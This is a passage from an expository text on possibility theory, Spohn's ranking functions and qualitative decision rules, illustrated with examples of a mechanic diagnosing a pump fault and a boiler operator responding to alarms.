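Someone who distrusts the mechanic's decimals can use only their order. The grades 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then mean the same as 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and they no longer limit any probabilities. She can still compare two statements by comparing the most plausible state in which each is true, as the philosopher David Lewis did in 1973 for statements about what would have happened if things had been different. It is unclear whether Shackle's potential surprise is numerical or ordinal. Dubois and Prade list it with the fully numerical scales, whereas Spohn considers it ordinal in effect.

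An ordering of possibilities is enough to interpret rules that allow exceptions. Dubois and Prade interpret "if A, then generally B" to mean that "A and B" is more possible than "A and not B". The mechanic therefore accepts "if it isn't the seal, it is generally the valve", since the possibility that it is the valve (0.6) is greater than the possibility that it is neither (0.3). A probabilistic version would require the valve's probability to exceed one half once she has excluded the seal. Under the first permitted distribution in the table above, that probability is 0.3/0.6, or exactly one half, so the probabilistic version fails.

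The ordinal test suits a computer that stores many rules of thumb and has no statistics. It can also mislead, because the mechanic would still accept the rule about the valve even if she thought of ten more faults, each as possible as a burnt-out motor.

### Two rules for learning

The mechanic opens the pump and finds the seal intact. Possibility theory has two rules for revising her grades.

| | a | b | c | d |
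|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After, by the product rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| After, by the minimum rule | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The product rule copies the definition of conditional probability:

Π(A given B) = Π(A and B) / Π(B).

Since "not a" had a possibility of 0.6, she divides the remaining values by 0.6. This keeps the motor half as possible as the valve, so the rule makes sense only if such ratios are meaningful.

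The minimum rule starts from the assumption that

Π(A and B) = min{Π(A given B), Π(B)}.

This is Shackle's rule for a chain of events with the scale reversed, and it too can leave the conditional value undetermined. For the valve, 0.6 = min{x, 0.6} holds for any x from 0.6 to 1. The minimum rule takes the largest value, here 1, following the principle of minimal specificity. The most possible of the remaining states rises to 1, and the others keep their grades. The rule needs only the order of the grades.

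Her necessity for the valve is now 0.5 by the product rule and 0.7 by the minimum rule. Before she opened the pump, she was certain of "a or b" to degree 0.7, and the minimum rule transfers all of that certainty to b. The product rule transfers less because an intact seal conflicted with her earlier view of the pump.

Spohn, in a 2009 survey of ranking theory, finds the minimum rule unacceptable. Under this rule, a conditional possibility can only be 1 or the old value of "A and B". The rule also implies an odd symmetry. If the possibility of A given B and the possibility of B given A are both below 1, they must be equal. The possibility of "b or c" given "a or c" and the possibility of "a or c" given "b or c" are therefore both 0.3, whereas the product rule gives 0.3 and 0.5. A defender could reply that a bare ordering has no way to calculate intermediate values, but that is a reason to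 want more than an ordering when the task is to learn from evidence.

The product rule also makes a strong assumption if the grades stand for a set of probability distributions. The obvious way to update a set is to condition every distribution in it. One permitted distribution gives the seal a probability of 0.9 and the casing 0.1, so ruling out the seal raises the casing's probability to 1. Other permitted distributions do the same for the valve and the motor. The upper probability of each remaining fault is therefore 1, and the mechanic no longer has any opinion about which one is to blame.

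She gets the product rule's figures if she first discards every distribution that gave "not a" a probability below its maximum of 0.6. The highest probability for the motor is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and for the casing 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Dubois and Prade note that Dempster updated belief functions in the same way. So the product rule lets her keep useful opinions, but only by trusting the distributions that best predicted what she found, and one observation is weak evidence for trusting them.

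### Where the numbers come from

Spohn also objects that possibility theory has no clear theory of measurement, since nobody has settled what its degrees measure. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) had already conceded in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* that numerical possibilities lacked the variety of practical definitions available for probabilities. They proposed two new definitions, one based on frequencies and the other on bets. The other two main sources of numerical possibilities are confidence statements and likelihoods.

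Confidence statements are the most direct. The mechanic's three certainties were an example, and an expert can give similar statements about a quantity by naming several intervals, each wider than the last and more certain to contain it. If she knows only an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread), Chebyshev's inequality supplies the intervals. It allows a value λ standard deviations from the average to have a possibility of 1/λ², up to a maximum of 1. For a repair that takes ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, the possibility of 14 hours is 0.25 and that of 16 hours is about 0.11. These figures are never too low for any probability distribution with that average and standard deviation, so they are much higher than necessary for most.

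Statisticians also produce nested intervals, but they usually report only one, at the arbitrary confidence level of 95 per cent. Dubois and colleagues point out that a possibility distribution can represent the intervals for every level at once. If the intervals contain the true value as often as their confidence levels require, the resulting necessities have the guarantee that statisticians call validity.

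The other three sources can all lead to the mechanic's grades of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although they start from different numbers.

| Source | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past breakdowns | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a grinding noise, given the fault | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Prices for one-euro bets (rounded) | 0.642 | 0.242 | 0.092 | 0.025 |

To convert frequencies, she ranks the faults from most to least common and gives each one its own share plus the shares of all the rarer ones. The valve gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Dubois and Prade show that no lower set of grades in the same order would cover the original probabilities. Guo uses a simpler method, dividing each probability by the largest, but the resulting grades don't always cover the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the second and third outcomes get 1/3 each, so "second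 or third" also gets 1/3 although its probability is 0.4. Even the better conversion loses information, because the grades are compatible with many distributions besides the one in the records. Someone with good records should therefore have a reason for converting them, such as needing to combine them with an expert's looser opinions.

In the second row, the mechanic heard a grinding noise before the pump stopped. A fault's likelihood is the probability of that noise if the fault had occurred. She divides every likelihood by the largest, 0.8, to get the four grades. Dubois and Prade also argue that likelihoods should follow the rule for "or". The probability of the noise given "b or c" is an average of 0.48 and 0.24, so it can't exceed 0.48. If "b or c" must also be at least as well supported as b alone, its likelihood must be 0.48. A Bayesian would reject that condition, because the average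 is normally lower than 0.48.

Likelihoods don't reflect how common each fault is. If cracked casings were a hundred times as common as worn seals, then after the noise a cracked casing would be ten times as probable as a worn seal, since 100 × 0.08 is ten times 0.8. The possibility of a cracked casing would still be 0.1, but that would no longer be an upper bound on its probability. So identical grades can permit different conclusions, depending on where they came from.

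Bets raise the problem of the two travellers again, since both might offer equal prices on every candidate. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat a person's prices as only a partial record of her beliefs. They assume that she spreads each weight in a belief function evenly over the states in its set. The weight of 0.3 on "a or b", for example, adds 0.15 to the price of each. Many belief functions lead to the same prices, and Dubois and colleagues choose the one that commits her to the least. They prove that its sets always form a chain, so it is a possibility measure. If the prices are p₁, p₂ and so on,

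πᵢ = Σⱼ min{pᵢ, pⱼ}.

For the valve, this is 0.242 + 0.242 + 0.092 + 0.025, or about 0.6.

The formula is more cautious than the conversion for frequencies. If the mechanic's betting prices were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the shares in the records, her grades would be 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Dubois and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that frequencies are data worth preserving, while a bet may hide ignorance. If she offers equal prices on all four faults, each gets a possibility of 1. That would be right for the traveller who knows nothing, but it would lose what the other traveller knows about the lottery.

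Robin Giles had proposed a different use of bets in 1982, in which a person's buying and selling prices can differ. The most the mechanic will pay for a one-euro ticket on a statement is its lower probability, and the least she will accept for one is its upper probability. This does distinguish the travellers, since the one who knows about the lottery can buy and sell a ticket on any candidate at about 33 cents, while the other will buy only for nothing and sell only for a full euro. But the first traveller's prices don't form a possibility measure. For that, she would have to either pay nothing for a ticket or refuse to sell it for less than a euro, and this would have to hold for every ticket.

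## Ranking functions and how they learn

A boiler operator believes that her boiler has no fault. An alarm goes off, but she knows that it sometimes goes off for no reason, so she still believes the boiler is sound, though less firmly. When a second alarm on a separate circuit also goes off, she changes her mind. Spohn designed ranking functions to describe such changes in belief, for which Shackle had no settled rule.

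A ranking function gives each possibility a whole number as its degree of disbelief. At least one possibility must get 0, because one of them has to be true. The rank of a proposition A, written κ(A), is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which A is true, so ranks obey Shackle's rule for "or".

A contradiction gets a rank of infinity, the highest degree of disbelief. In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (1990), Spohn objected to giving that degree to anything else, as Shackle had allowed, because no later evidence could lower it.

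### Belief and the lottery

As with potential surprise, believing a proposition means disbelieving its negation. A person believes A when κ(not A) is above zero, and that rank is the strength of her belief. If A and "not A" both have rank zero, she suspends judgement.

Beliefs defined this way are consistent, since A and "not A" can't both have ranks above zero. They are also closed under "and", meaning that if she believes A and believes B, she believes "A and B". If κ(not A) is 2 and κ(not B) is 5, the negation of "A and B", which is "not A or not B", has rank min{2, 5} = 2. She therefore believes "A and B" with strength 2, the strength of the weaker belief.

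High probability does not behave like this, as the American philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 with the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If believing something means giving it a probability above 0.99, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. If her beliefs are closed under "and", she also believes that all the tickets will lose, although she knows that one will win. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

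Philosophers have responded in several ways. In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn writes that Richard Jeffrey gave up the notion of belief and kept only probability, while Isaac Levi kept both but gave every full belief a probability of 1. Others have given up closure. Spohn keeps belief and closure, and doesn't define belief by probability. The person is sure that some ticket will win, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or … wins" has rank zero, and at least one "ticket n wins" must have rank zero too. She has no reason to treat the tickets differently, so all of these propositions have rank zero, and she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

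This removes the contradiction, but it also means she can't believe her own ticket will lose, even in a lottery with a million tickets. Closure has a worse consequence when no rule guarantees a winner. Suppose an inspector has 1,000 parts and believes of each one, with strength 2, that it is sound. She must then believe with the same strength that they are all sound. But if each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the probability that at least one is faulty is above 99.99 per cent. Setting a higher threshold for belief, which Spohn allows, doesn't help because beliefs are closed under "and" at every threshold. Spohn regards closure as a basic requirement of rationality, but an inspector responsible for all 1,000 parts has good reason to reject it.

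### Two alarms

The conditional rank of B given A is

κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Equivalently, κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A), so degrees of disbelief add up along a chain of events. Ten successive failures with a rank of 3 each have a combined rank of 30, whereas Shackle's rule gives 3.

The operator initially gives a fault a rank of 3. An alarm has a rank of 2 if there is no fault and 0 if there is one.

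| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 3 | 0 |
| Add the rank of a first alarm in each case | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Subtract the smaller number, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the rank of a second alarm | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Subtract the smaller number, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number she subtracts is the rank of the alarm itself, which is as surprising as the less surprising way it could come about. After one alarm, she still believes that there is no fault, but with strength 1 instead of 3. After the second, she believes that there is a fault, with strength 1. For any hypothesis H and evidence E, the calculation is

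κ(H given E) = κ(H) + κ(E given H) − κ(E),

which is the counterpart of Bayes' rule.

Each alarm shifts the balance by 2 towards a fault, and other evidence can shift it back. Suppose a third sensor stays silent, and silence has a rank of 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. Adding these ranks to the last row gives 1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each leaves both at 0, so she suspends judgement.

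The second alarm has its full effect only if it is independent of the first, given whether there is a fault. If a surge in a shared power supply can set off both alarms, a second false alarm is no longer surprising after a first. The second alarm then has rank 0 given the first, whether or not there is a fault, so it should not change her mind.

### Why Shackle's rule could not do this

Shackle took the larger degree of surprise along a chain of events instead of adding the degrees. With the same numbers, "fault and alarm" has a surprise of max{3, 0} = 3, "no fault and alarm" has max{0, 2} = 2, and the alarm has min{3, 2} = 2. To find the surprise x of a fault given the alarm, the operator must solve 3 = max{2, x}, so x is 3. "No fault" must then be 0, so the alarm hasn't changed her beliefs. A thousand independent alarms would leave her equally sure that the boiler is sound. But if a false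 alarm had a surprise of 4 instead of 2, a single alarm would convince her that there was a fault. Under this rule, evidence of the same kind doesn't accumulate, so it either overturns a belief at once or never does.

Spohn reports that in 1961 Shackle briefly considered adding degrees of surprise, but rejected the idea because he thought taking the larger of the two was simpler and less unrealistic. Spohn suspects that Shackle also thought of surprise as only an ordering, in which case adding degrees would make no sense.

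An ordering is not enough. In the 1980s Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed a theory of belief revision in which a person gives up her least entrenched beliefs first. Their theory describes one revision well but doesn't determine a new order of entrenchment for the next, as Huber explains in *Ranking Theory*. Even a new order wouldn't determine how much evidence she needs to change her mind. If the operator had given a fault a rank of 30 instead of 3, the four combinations of fault or no fault with alarm or silence would still come in the same order, but she would need sixteen alarms instead of two to change her mind.

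The product rule of possibility theory can give the same results as subtracting ranks. If each rank r becomes a possibility of (½)ʳ, the operator starts with a possibility of 1/8 for a fault and 1/4 for a false alarm, and her beliefs change in the same way under the product rule. Spohn's arithmetic is therefore not unique to his theory. His account of what the numbers mean and how to measure them is more distinctive.

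### Evidence that may be wrong

So far the operator has been certain that she heard the alarms. Often a person is less sure, and Spohn gives his own ranking of sources: he believes something more firmly when he hears it himself than when he reads it in the newspaper, more firmly still when his wife tells him, and most firmly when he sees it. His rule for learning therefore takes two inputs, a proposition A and the firmness n with which the person now believes it. The new rank of any proposition B is

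κ′(B) = min{κ(B given A), n + κ(B given not A)}.

The differences between ranks within A stay the same, as do the differences between ranks outside A. Only the position of one group relative to the other changes.

Suppose the operator heard the first alarm herself, but learns of the second from a colleague who was standing next to a noisy pump. "No fault" has a rank of 1 if the second alarm sounded and 0 if it didn't, so its new rank is min{1, n + 0}, where n is how firmly she believes the report. If n is at least 1, she believes with strength 1 that there is a fault. If the report only makes her stop believing that the second alarm was silent, n is 0 and she suspends judgement about the fault. If she later discovers that the colleague heard a telephone, she can undo the change in her beliefs, because "the second alarm was silent" still has a finite rank.

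Since n is the firmness she ends up with, it doesn't measure how much a report adds on its own. If two people tell her the same thing and each report leaves her believing it with firmness 2, she ends at 2. The result also depends on which report comes last, which Levi considered a fault in the similar rule for probabilities. Huber replies that the objection confuses the evidence with its result. Prakash Shenoy's 1991 version of the rule instead takes as its input the amount by which the evidence shifts the ranks, so two independent reports that each shift them by 2 add up to a shift of 4, in either order. This version is better suited to a series of separate reports, such as the two alarms.

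### What a rank of 3 means

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a price for a bet. Ranks need a comparable test, because without one the difference between a rank of 3 and a rank of 30 would be only a vague feeling.

Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, proposes measuring ranks by counting witnesses. In his example, he disbelieves that Sacramento is the capital of California, and passers-by tell him that it is. If he stops disbelieving it after exactly n people, his initial rank for that claim was n. The people must be independent of one another, and each must be only minimally reliable. Huber admits that real witnesses rarely satisfy these conditions, since one person may convince someone whom twenty others could not.

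Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, need no witnesses. They ask what a person would still believe after giving up some of her beliefs one after another. To give up a belief, she lowers the ranks of all the possibilities in which it is false by the same amount, until the lowest reaches zero. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, sets out the method in four steps, and the boiler can illustrate the first two. These are the operator's ranks before any alarm, for a single sensor:

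| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 3 | 4 |
| No fault | 2 | 0 |

The first step is to find the order of her beliefs by firmness. She believes "no fault" and "no alarm". If she has to give up at least one of them, she drops "no alarm" and keeps "no fault", which shows that she holds "no fault" more firmly.

In the second step, she gives up both beliefs completely. Lowering the top row by 3 makes it 0 and 1, which leaves her with no opinion about a fault or about an alarm. But she still believes "if there is an alarm, there is a fault" and "if there is silence, there is no fault", so an alarm is a reason for her to expect a fault. We can therefore tell from her yes-or-no answers that the difference between the two ranks in the top row, 3 − 4 = −1, is smaller than the difference in the bottom row, 2 − 0 = 2.

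The third step extends such comparisons to all propositions, and the fourth uses a standard theorem about measurement to turn them into numbers. This fixes everything except the unit. Doubling all her ranks would change none of her answers, but changing 3 to 30 and leaving the rest alone would change some.

This is an advance on Shackle, whose numbers gave little more than an order. The method also avoids bets, so it doesn't matter that a prize might be worth less to someone who has just been ruined. However, it requires many propositions with equal ranks, and a person who can say what she would believe after giving up some of her current beliefs. It also can't show whether two advisers who both report a rank of 3 disbelieve something equally, since each may use a different unit. Spohn compares this to the old problem of comparing one person's utility with another's.

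### Why disbelief should follow the rule for "or"

Shackle hardly defended this rule, but Huber does so with a consistency argument that counts the witnesses needed to end a disbelief. Suppose it would take six witnesses to end a woman's disbelief in snow and eight to end her disbelief in hail.

If only four people were needed for "snow or hail" and five told her "it will snow or hail", she would no longer disbelieve the combination, but she would still disbelieve snow and disbelieve hail. She would then believe "no snow" and "no hail" without believing "neither".

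Suppose six people are enough to end her disbelief in snow, but seven are needed for "snow or hail". If six people told her "it will snow", they would also be telling her that it will snow or hail. She would stop disbelieving "snow" but still disbelieve "snow or hail". She would then believe "neither snow nor hail" without believing "no snow", which follows from it.

Only six avoids both results. Huber proves the general theorem that a person's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, and will stay so whatever she is told, if and only if her degrees of disbelief obey the rules for ranks. The proof is correct, but it gives her a reason to obey those rules only if her beliefs ought to be closed under logic. Someone who thinks the inspector may believe each part sound without believing that all 1,000 are sound will reject that assumption. Arguments for probability also rest on assumptions.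 The best known shows that a person whose betting prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money, which matters only if her degrees of belief ought to set her prices.

Another way to compare the measures is by their accuracy. In 2014, Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy proposed scoring people on whether they are more confident in truths than in falsehoods, and their score favoured probabilities and belief functions over ranks. Raidl and Spohn, in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, object that this score only penalises mistaken comparisons. Their own score also rewards correct ones, and it favours ranks. Since the result depends on the scoring method, neither score can show which measure is most accurate without a separate argument for using that score.

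### Ranks in automated reasoning

Ranks have been most useful in programs that reason from rules with exceptions. These programs interpret the rules as Dubois and Prade do, but with ranks instead of degrees of possibility. Judea Pearl's System Z, from 1990, gives each possibility the lowest rank that the rules allow. Given the rules "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", it assigns rank 0 to a flying bird that isn't a penguin, 1 to a penguin that is a flightless bird, and 2 to a flying penguin. If the only input is that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies. If the fact that Tweety is a penguin is then added, it withdraws that conclusion and concludes that Tweety doesn't fly.

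More recently, Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues have extended the method so that a program can repeatedly give up beliefs while preserving its conditional beliefs as far as possible, and Skiba and Thimm's *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Abstract Argumentation* applies ranks to networks of arguments that attack one another. These tools work out what follows from stated rules and arguments, but they don't show that ranks would predict events better than probabilities.

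### Ranks and probabilities

Almost every theorem about probability becomes a theorem about ranks if minima replace sums, addition replaces multiplication, and subtraction replaces division. Methods that rely on independence also work for ranks, including Bayesian networks, the diagrams of dependence that let computers handle many uncertain variables at once.

The translation suggests that a rank is an order of magnitude. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, a fault has a probability of about 0.001 and a false alarm 0.01. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault, and stays silent with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

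| | Rank of a fault | Rank of no fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0 | 0.1% |
| After one alarm | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| After two alarms | 0 | 1 | 89% |
| After two alarms and a silence | 0 | 0 | 45% |

The agreement is good because there are only two hypotheses. If the boiler can instead have any of 100 different faults, each with a rank of 3, "some fault" still has a rank of 3, and after one alarm the operator still believes there is no fault. But a hundred probabilities of 0.001 add up to 0.1, and one alarm raises the probability of a fault to 91 per cent.

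Rounding also causes errors. If false alarms occur one time in 30, their rank could be rounded to 1 or 2. The operator believes in a fault after two alarms if the rank is 2, but only after four if it is 1. The probability of a fault, by contrast, rises from 42 per cent after two alarms to 95 per cent after three. In his 1990 paper, Spohn conceded that he saw no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks.

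The match becomes exact if each rank stands for an infinitesimal factor, a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Adding a hundred probabilities of the same order of magnitude then gives a probability of that same order. Spohn proved this result, and many AI researchers read ranks this way. In *The Probability of a Possibility*, Boutilier treats a state with a higher level of possibility as arbitrarily more probable than one with a lower level.

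Spohn nevertheless rejects this reading. If believing something meant giving it a probability only infinitesimally below 1, people should be willing to bet their lives on anything they believe. Spohn would not do that for most of his own beliefs, such as who will win an election. If an ordinary small factor replaced the infinitesimal, belief would be high probability, and the lottery paradox would return.

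Boutilier combines the two measures by spreading probabilities over the states within each level of possibility. This lets a person learn something to which she had given a probability of zero and still have sensible probabilities afterwards. Spohn describes a similar combination and finds it elegant, but in both versions anything a person disbelieves has a probability of zero, and even her weakest belief has a probability of 1. He therefore prefers to develop the two theories separately, and says he doesn't know how ranks and probabilities are related.

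That answer is a serious problem for anyone who has to act. After the first alarm, the operator believes with strength 1 that the boiler is sound. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the chance of a fault is 8 per cent, and she should shut the boiler down if an explosion could kill people. If each rank stands for a factor of a thousand, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, and she might keep it running. On Spohn's view, strength 1 doesn't correspond to any probability, so she can't calculate an expected utility. She needs another way to weigh her belief against what is at stake, such as the utility theory that Giang and Shenoy built for ranks.

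## Choice rules built on possibility and ranks

Shackle's chooser decides using only one gain and one loss. Later researchers looked for rules that take every state into account, as expected utility does, but use degrees of possibility or disbelief instead of probabilities. The example of the mechanic with the broken pump shows how much the choice of rule matters.

She can restart the pump at once or replace it. If the casing is cracked, restarting the pump would burst it. The table gives her losses in thousands of euros.

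| | worn seal | blocked valve | burnt-out motor | cracked casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss if she restarts | 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Loss if she replaces | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Pessimistic and optimistic values

*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (2001), by Dubois, Prade and Régis Sabbadin, justifies two rules that need only an ordering. If π(s) is the possibility of state s and u(s) is the utility of the option's result in that state, then

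pessimistic value = min over s of max{1 − π(s), u(s)},

optimistic value = max over s of min{π(s), u(s)}.

A pessimist rates an option highly only if it turns out well in every fairly possible state, while an optimist does so if it turns out well in at least one. If every state is perfectly possible, the pessimistic value is the utility of the worst result, which is the criterion the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950.

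Suppose the mechanic gives a loss of 0 a utility of 1, and losses of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 utilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. For restarting, the calculation is:

| Fault | 1 − possibility | Utility | Larger of the two | Smaller of possibility and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worn seal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blocked valve | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| burnt-out motor | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cracked casing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

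Restarting the pump has a pessimistic value of 0.7, the lowest number in the fourth column, and an optimistic value of 1, the highest in the last. Replacing it scores 0.4 on both rules, so restarting it is better under both. The motor determines the pessimistic value, and the exploding casing does not affect it, because a state with a possibility of 0.1 can never bring that value below 0.9, however bad its result.

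When an option has only two possible results, the pessimistic value replaces the average with the median of three numbers: the two utilities and the certainty of getting the better result. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (1998), give the example of a driver choosing a route to a meeting. Say that a short delay has a utility of 0.8 and a long delay from a traffic jam has 0.2. If she is certain to degree 0.9 that there is no jam, the route is worth 0.8 to her, as though the delay were sure to be short. If her certainty is 0.5, the route is worth 0.5. If it is 0.1, the route is worth 0.2, as though the jam were sure to happen.

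### One scale for two things

Like Guo's formulas, both rules need a single scale for possibilities and utilities. Comparing a possibility with a utility has a definite meaning. Suppose a gamble gives the best outcome if some statement is true and the worst if it is false, and a person is certain of the statement to degree 0.8. On the pessimistic rule, an outcome has a utility of 0.8 for her if she is indifferent between having it for sure and taking the gamble.

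This test shows that her utilities were reckless. She is certain to degree 0.9 that the casing isn't cracked. Because she gave a loss of 10 a utility of only 0.8, she has to prefer a gamble that costs 1,000 if the casing is cracked over a sure loss of 10. Suppose she would actually pay 100 to avoid that gamble. Then a loss of 100 must have a utility above 0.9, say 0.92, and smaller losses must have higher utilities, say 0.94 for 50 and 0.97 for 10. Restarting now has a pessimistic value of 0.9, which comes from her degree of certainty that the casing isn't cracked. Replacing the pump has a value of 0.92, so she should replace it.

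The pessimistic rule can therefore take account of a remote disaster, but only if the chooser has already judged how the disaster compares with the smaller losses. The rule needs only the order of the combined list of possibilities and utilities. Dubois and colleagues call the common scale a strong assumption, but note that standard utility theory makes it too. They also report that attempts to do without it led to methods that were either indecisive or very risky.

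### The conditions behind the rules

Dubois and colleagues derive the rules from conditions on a person's preferences among acts, as Savage did for expected utility. They keep the condition that she can rank all acts, require that improving some of an act's results never makes the act worse, and drop the sure-thing principle. For the pessimistic rule they add a much stronger condition. If she prefers both g and h to f, she must also prefer the combined act to f, where the combined act gives the worse of g's and h's results in each state.

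A coin toss shows what this requires. Suppose that g pays €100 on heads, h pays €100 on tails, and f is a sure €1. Whichever way the coin lands, the worse of g and h pays nothing, so anyone who preferred each bet to the sure euro would have to prefer nothing to a euro. A pessimist who has no reason to favour heads or tails must therefore keep the €1 rather than exchange it for an even chance of €100.

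Under the optimistic rule's matching condition, if she prefers f to both g and h, she must also prefer f to the act that gives the better result in each state. Now let f be a sure €99. The better result of the two bets is always €100, so she can't prefer the €99 to both bets. An optimist with no reason to favour either side of the coin must therefore consider either bet at least as good as €99. Few people would accept either condition once they saw what it implied.

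Dubois and colleagues see this refusal to average as suited to one-off decisions. In their example, someone enters a raffle for a trip to the seaside, and the organisers then change the prize to a trip to the mountains, which she likes less. On their rule, the change makes no difference to her if she doubts that she will win, and if she is confident enough of winning, the new raffle is as good as a certain trip to the mountains. Someone who maximises expected utility thinks the new raffle worse than both the old one and a certain trip to the mountains, and so, they say, is "acting as if the decision problem is faced repeatedly". But she can hold both opinions about a single raffle, because the prize matters if she wins, and a certain trip removes the risk of losing.

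### The drowning effect

In the coin and raffle examples, one state determines an option's value and hides differences in all the others, which researchers call the drowning effect. Suppose the mechanic could fit a guard that cut the loss from a burst casing from 1,000 to 100. With her original utilities, the last row of the calculation would change from max{0.9, 0} to max{0.9, 0.4}, which is still 0.9. The value of restarting stays at 0.7, so the rule gives her no reason to fit the guard, even if it is free. The optimistic rule is worse in this respect, because any option that goes perfectly when the seal is worn gets the top score of 1, whatever happens in the other states.

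Giang and Shenoy objected to a related result. A pessimist rates a prospect no higher than a certain loss of $1,000 if a loss of $1,000 and a gain of $1,000,000 are both perfectly possible.

In *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, Weng (2005) attributes the problem partly to a shortage of grades. With five outcomes and a scale of 11 levels, Weng's counting formula gives 61,051 different possibility distributions. Giang and Shenoy's rule, which unites the pessimistic and optimistic values, has only 21 grades for these distributions, and the pessimistic rule alone has 11.

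The usual fix is to break ties. For each option, the mechanic pairs (1 − possibility) with the utility for every fault, writing the larger number first. She then orders each option's pairs from worst to best and compares the two lists pair by pair until she finds a difference.

| | Worst pair | Next | Next | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without the guard | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.9, 0 | 1, 0 |
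| Restart with the guard | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

The third pair makes the guard the better choice. This refined rule keeps every strict preference of the original rule, and it always prefers an option that is better in some possible state and no worse in any other.

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, proved that repairing the rules in this way leads back to a special kind of expected utility. Its probabilities and utilities must be spaced so far apart that a difference at one level outweighs all the differences at lower levels combined. In the mechanic's case, we can convert possibilities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into weights of 1, 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³¹, and convert the badness of each result, 1 minus its utility, in the same way. Multiplying the two weights for each fault and adding the products then ranks the options exactly as the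 table does.

So a person who avoids the drowning effect this way still behaves like someone who gives a burnt-out motor a probability of about one in ten million and a cracked casing less than one in a million trillion trillion. She still can't make ordinary trade-offs either. The guard breaks a tie, but she would give it up for the smallest improvement on the scale in the outcome if the motor has burnt out.

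A person also has to decide whether to be a pessimist or an optimist before she can use the rules. In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2001), Giang and Shenoy ask how she would classify herself and what she should do if she were unsure. In expected utility theory, everyone uses the same rule, and a person's utilities reflect how cautious she is.

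### Utilities for ranks

After one alarm, the boiler operator couldn't tell whether a belief of strength 1 was firm enough to justify keeping the boiler running. Giang and Shenoy's *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2000) offers a way to decide, adapting the method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to derive utilities from choices between lotteries.

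The operator compares each outcome with a gamble between the best outcome (the boiler runs normally) and the worst (it explodes). Suppose shutting down for a day seems to her as good as running a boiler she believes to be sound with strength 3. The shutdown then has a value of 3. Running the boiler has a value equal to the strength of her actual belief that it is sound, which was 3 before the alarm and is 1 after it. So she was indifferent before the alarm, and now she should shut the boiler down, even though she still believes nothing is wrong with it. She never has to convert a rank into a probability, but she does have to judge what strength of belief would make running the boiler as good as shutting it down.

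For outcomes in general, the theory uses a pair of numbers ⟨x, y⟩. They are the degrees to which a person disbelieves in getting the best outcome and the worst outcome in the matching gamble. At least one of them is zero, and the outcome's value is y − x. If an option leads to outcome i with rank rᵢ, its own pair is

⟨minᵢ (rᵢ + xᵢ), minᵢ (rᵢ + yᵢ)⟩.

This is the formula for expected utility, translated from probabilities into ranks.

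Spohn illustrates the theory with an academic who has a moderately satisfying tenured job. She gets an offer of an exciting research post that isn't yet tenured. If she does well, she will have tenure after five years, which is the best outcome. If not, she will have to look for another job, which is the worst. She considers her present job as good as a gamble between these two outcomes when she suspends judgement about which will occur, so its pair is ⟨0, 0⟩. If nothing else mattered, she should move if she believes she will succeed and stay if she believes she won't.

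Her present employer now offers her a chance of promotion, and if she isn't promoted she keeps the job she has. Let the promotion have a value of 4. If she believes with strength 2 that she will get it, her present job comes with a rank of 2, and the pair for staying is

⟨min{0, 2 + 0}, min{4, 2 + 0}⟩ = ⟨0, 2⟩.

The table uses negative numbers for beliefs that she will fail.

| Belief in getting tenure | Belief in promotion | Value of moving | Value of staying | Choice |
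|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | move |
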